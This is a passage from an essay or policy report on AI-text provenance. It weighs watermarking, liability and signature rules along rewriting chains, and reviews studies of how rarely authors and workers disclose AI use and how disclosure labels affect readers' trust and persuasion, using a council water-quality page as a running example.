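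When one company's agent drafts a text and another company's agent summarizes it, the summary would erase most of the drafting agent's mark. Making the drafting agent's provider liable would punish it for the other company's rewriting. Liability is harder still to assign when someone removes the marks deliberately. Slaughter and May ask who should be liable if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it, the provider whose marks failed or the platform that carried it. Blaming the provider seems unfair if its marks met the required standard.

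Ending the exemptions for agents' messages and short texts would mean more of the text is marked in the chain where nobody breaks a rule. But the resident and the news site's readers would still have no reason to look for the marks.

The last publisher knows its audience and can put a label where people will see it. But it may know the least about where the text came from, like the news site in the water-quality chain. Sekwenz sees a similar problem with tools that let users report AI content, because users may not recognise AI content and some will make false accusations.

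A strict duty would at least make publishers ask their sources, but it would also tempt them to label everything "may contain AI". In the chain without a breach, it would require both a private resident and a small news site to investigate an email from the council. That is too much to expect of the resident, who had good reason to trust it.

If everyone in the chain has a duty, one careless company can't excuse itself by pointing to the others. WITNESS wanted each provider to keep the existing record of tools and operations and add its own entry, while protecting personal details by default. This would help when files pass between systems that support such records. A simple ban on removing marks would do little in either version of the water-quality chain, because nobody removes a mark deliberately.

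A duty to pass on what one knows would help more, because it would have required the employee to mention the AI summary in the email. But such a duty would cover so much everyday correspondence that no authority could check it all. It would be more practical if it applied only to organisations, and only to factual text they give to the public or prepare for publication.

The simplest rule is that whoever signs a text answers for it, whatever its origin. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a related "downstream principle", under which each party is responsible for accepting what it receives and an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The council would then answer for the lead figure on its website, and the news site for its translation, even if neither had heard of the drafting agent. The rule needs no watermark and works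 after any number of rewrites.

But readers don't learn about the AI from it, and it fails when the signature is false. Nobody could have held "Ervin B. Hoskins" to account, because he did not exist. It can also be too harsh on people who only pass on what a public body told them. In the chain without a breach, the council should answer for its email, and the news site for how it checked and presented the quotation, but it would be unreasonable to hold the resident responsible for the council's mistake.

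For accuracy, the signature rule is the best of the four, because the organisation that signs a text can check it without knowing who or what wrote it. For disclosure, each organisation should tell the next recipient what it knows about AI involvement, and its software should add the notice by default so that employees don't have to remember. In the chain without a breach, the council's email would include a line about the AI summary. It would also mention the drafting agent if the summarising agent's provider had to name its sources. The resident could still delete that line before posting the paragraph, and a law against that would be hard to justify.

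## What labels do to writers and readers

A rule that each organisation passes on what it knows about AI involvement depends on people being willing to disclose it. Many academic journals have required authors to disclose AI use since 2023, but most authors who use AI still seem not to.

### How often people disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70 per cent required authors to disclose AI use. AI writing had spread just as fast in those journals as in the rest. The study also searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for disclosures.

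Two medical publishers asked every author whether they had used AI. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the answers at 49 BMJ Group journals (*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*), and Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues did the same at 13 JAMA Network journals (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). Mohapatra and Pruthi looked for AI disclosure statements in papers from two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, 2026).

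| Papers | Source | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Many fields, since 2023 | He and Bu | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–25 | Perlis and colleagues | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | AlFayyad and colleagues | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submitted | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 64% |

The first figure is low partly because He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgements. The rate had reached 0.43 per cent by early 2025, when they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for each one that disclosed it. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50 to 76 per cent of researchers report using AI, though that includes any use in research, not just use in a particular manuscript. The conference rates may be higher because computer scientists are more open about AI. Some of the ICLR statements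 are also from authors who report using no AI.

An honest disclosure of AI use may not be about the writing. *AI and the research assistant*, a 2026 study of economics working papers, found that most economists who disclosed AI use were describing how they used it for data or code. Only about one in eight of the papers that a detector flagged for AI prose disclosed any AI use, and only about one in seven of the papers with a disclosure were flagged.

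*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found disclosures in seven of 200 flagged articles, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public AI policy. It also describes a Calexico Chronicle story that the detector classed as human-written except for one quotation, which somebody had probably sent to the reporter. A reporter in that position has nothing to disclose, because the AI was used before the quotation reached them.

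Office workers often don't disclose their AI use either. University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries that began in November 2024. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* puts the share who had not been open about using AI at work at 57 per cent. This may be getting less common, at least in the United States. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that in a software company's survey of 2,037 American workers, the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7 per cent in 2025 to 32.5 per cent in 2026.

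People also expect more openness from others than from themselves. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a company poll of 7,200 adults, in which 46 per cent would not disclose AI's role in their own work but 54 per cent thought other people should. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found a similar gap using invented scenarios. When a writer had used AI with little deliberate intent, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less necessary. An employee who pastes in an AI summary out of habit is therefore unlikely to mention it, although a colleague reading it would particularly want to know.

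### What honesty costs

Writers have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found in each that people who disclosed AI use lost trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20 per cent less. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

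*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) reports a later experiment on why disclosing AI use can lower trust. Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a co-worker. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. They also saw him as less committed and less authentic, and his way of working as less typical.

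The sample was small, and a dismissal letter is one of the worst places to admit using AI, so the penalty might be smaller for a paragraph on tap water. If people penalize AI use because it seems unusual, the penalty should also shrink as AI becomes routine. Schilke and Reimann think this is possible but have not shown it.

Disclosure can also count against a writer when the reader is an AI system. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of research papers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised a statement that AI had done all the work. An honest note on the drafting agent's briefing would contain the same statement.

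### Why people drop the label

Hiding AI use is risky because being found out damages trust more than disclosing it does. Ober quotes Schilke as calling exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome". Schilke and Reimann (2025) conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that being upfront may be the better policy.

That depends on the chance of getting caught. Let D be the trust a writer loses by disclosing, E the trust they lose if somebody exposes them, and p the probability of exposure. On average, hiding AI use costs less than disclosing it when

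p × E < D

If being exposed harmed a writer twice as much as disclosing AI use, the writer could expect less harm from hiding it whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. The council employee's chance is far below that, because the edits pushed the summary's watermark under the detection threshold and only the vendor can search its logs.

The colleague has even less reason to keep a label. If the employee's email mentioned AI and the colleague left that line off the council's website, she could say she had only posted what she received. The experiments tested people who disclosed their own use of AI, so they don't show whether passing on somebody else's disclosure harms the person who does it. But she gains nothing by keeping the line, and the page may look better without it.

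A compulsory disclosure rule changes this only if somebody enforces it. Schilke and Reimann warn that otherwise people who comply are trusted less, while those who don't comply lose nothing. Authors interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an honour system with no means of checking, and several preferred vague statements because they worried about how readers would react.

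Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to comply with disclosure rules. But a false alarm would look like catching someone who had hidden their AI use, so a person who had not used AI could suffer the largest loss of trust. Detectors do badly on office text that several people have edited, so for that text the risk seems to outweigh the benefit.

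### Whether labels change readers' minds

Labels seem to reduce the influence of a text less than they reduce trust in its writer. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but participants saw either a label crediting an expert AI model, a label crediting a human policy expert, or no label. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

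The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95 per cent of those who saw the label believed it, so these results weren't due to people ignoring or doubting it. Older participants, however, found the message about three points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

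Studies disagree about whether labels make text seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people rate text as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy it described, but did not change their support for the policy. Gallegos and colleagues may have missed this drop in perceived accuracy because their label described the AI as an expert, which a council's label on its water page would not do.

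The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one, especially a human expert. In another experiment, where the messages matched each reader's personality, the label made little difference. The comparison with a human expert is less relevant to labelling laws, because most human text online carries no label.

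An "AI" label on the council's paragraph would therefore probably make some residents doubt the lead figure but do little to stop a wrong figure from influencing them. So labels are a weak defence against influence campaigns, even if the people running them used labels.

### What readers make of unlabelled text

Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabelled text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on warnings attached to disputed content. When only some items carried a warning, people found the others more credible, and this "implied truth" effect persisted after researchers explained how the labelling worked. The effect may be weaker for AI labels because, unlike those warnings, they are not judgements about truth.

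In a related study, readers trusted human-written Airbnb profiles less when they thought AI had written them, but only if they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon's bookshop is such a mixture, and so is the web as a whole, now that about a quarter of its pages contain AI text.

Without a label, readers disagree about whether a person or AI wrote a text. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 per cent of those who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Readers' guesses may depend on whether they like the text. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whatever the real source. If the same is true of text, readers would be especially likely to credit a clear, fluent AI paragraph to a person.

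This matters for the water page because labels get lost easily. If the council labels some pages and residents trust the others more as a result, that extra trust would go to pages the chemist has checked, which deserve it, but also to the unchecked water paragraph if it had lost its label.

### What different wordings convey

Readers may take the label "AI-generated" to mean more automation than was involved. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which the label lowered trust in headlines, even true ones, because readers thought AI had written the whole text. A press officer who used Claude to tidy up a human draft would mislead readers by labeling it "AI-generated". The same paper reports that people took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to deceive them, but did not read "AI-generated" that way.

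"AI-assisted" is as vague as "AI was used", and the evidence on milder wordings seems contradictory. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment in which readers found research abstracts clearest when a person had written them and a model had edited them. Fully AI-written abstracts came last for quality and trust. But when Schilke and Reimann tested a note saying that AI had only proofread the work, trust still fell.

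One explanation is that readers judge the text and its writer separately. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which an AI label didn't change people's trust in the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. A mild label may therefore embarrass the employee while doing little harm to the council's paragraph.

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said a person had reviewed the work. The label "reviewed by a person" also leaves out who the person was and what they checked, so somebody who corrected two sentences could honestly use it. More detail would help, but *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found a trade-off in news writing between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article. Not every form of disclosure lowered trust, however.

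Disclosures often omit the detail that people want. The computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected a disclosure to say that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98 per cent of the actual disclosures at EMNLP and 77 per cent at ICLR did not say this.

### Labels or accuracy

Labels lower trust in true statements as well as false ones, which hurts honest people. One alternative is to focus on accuracy and hold whoever signs a text responsible for it. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance* (2026) quotes the medical publisher as holding authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including text "produced solely by humans".

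The newspaper audit cites Pew surveys in which 76 per cent of Americans considered it important to know whether the text they were reading was AI-generated, and 56 per cent said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. That caution may be justified. The researchers found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 articles that their detector had classed as AI-generated, and in five of 100 that it had classed as human. A label would have given readers a useful warning, although many of the AI articles contained no such errors.

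Labels are probably most useful before publication. Participants in these experiments mostly read a text once and gave an opinion, whereas the council's colleague can act on what she learns. If the email said that AI had written the summary, she could ask the chemist to check the lead figure before she posted the summary. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the label makes the summary less persuasive.

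Checking the figure still matters more, but the council can do that and label the text too. If software added the same label by default to every summary from the council's agent, the label would no longer suggest that one employee had taken a shortcut. Schilke and Reimann's account of the penalty implies that the label would then reduce trust less.

The council could combine the two approaches on the public page: "Drafted by AI. The council's chemist checked the figures against the spring samples." The experiments with milder wordings suggest that even this might reduce trust in the council somewhat, but a resident who doubted the figure for lead would know whom to ask.
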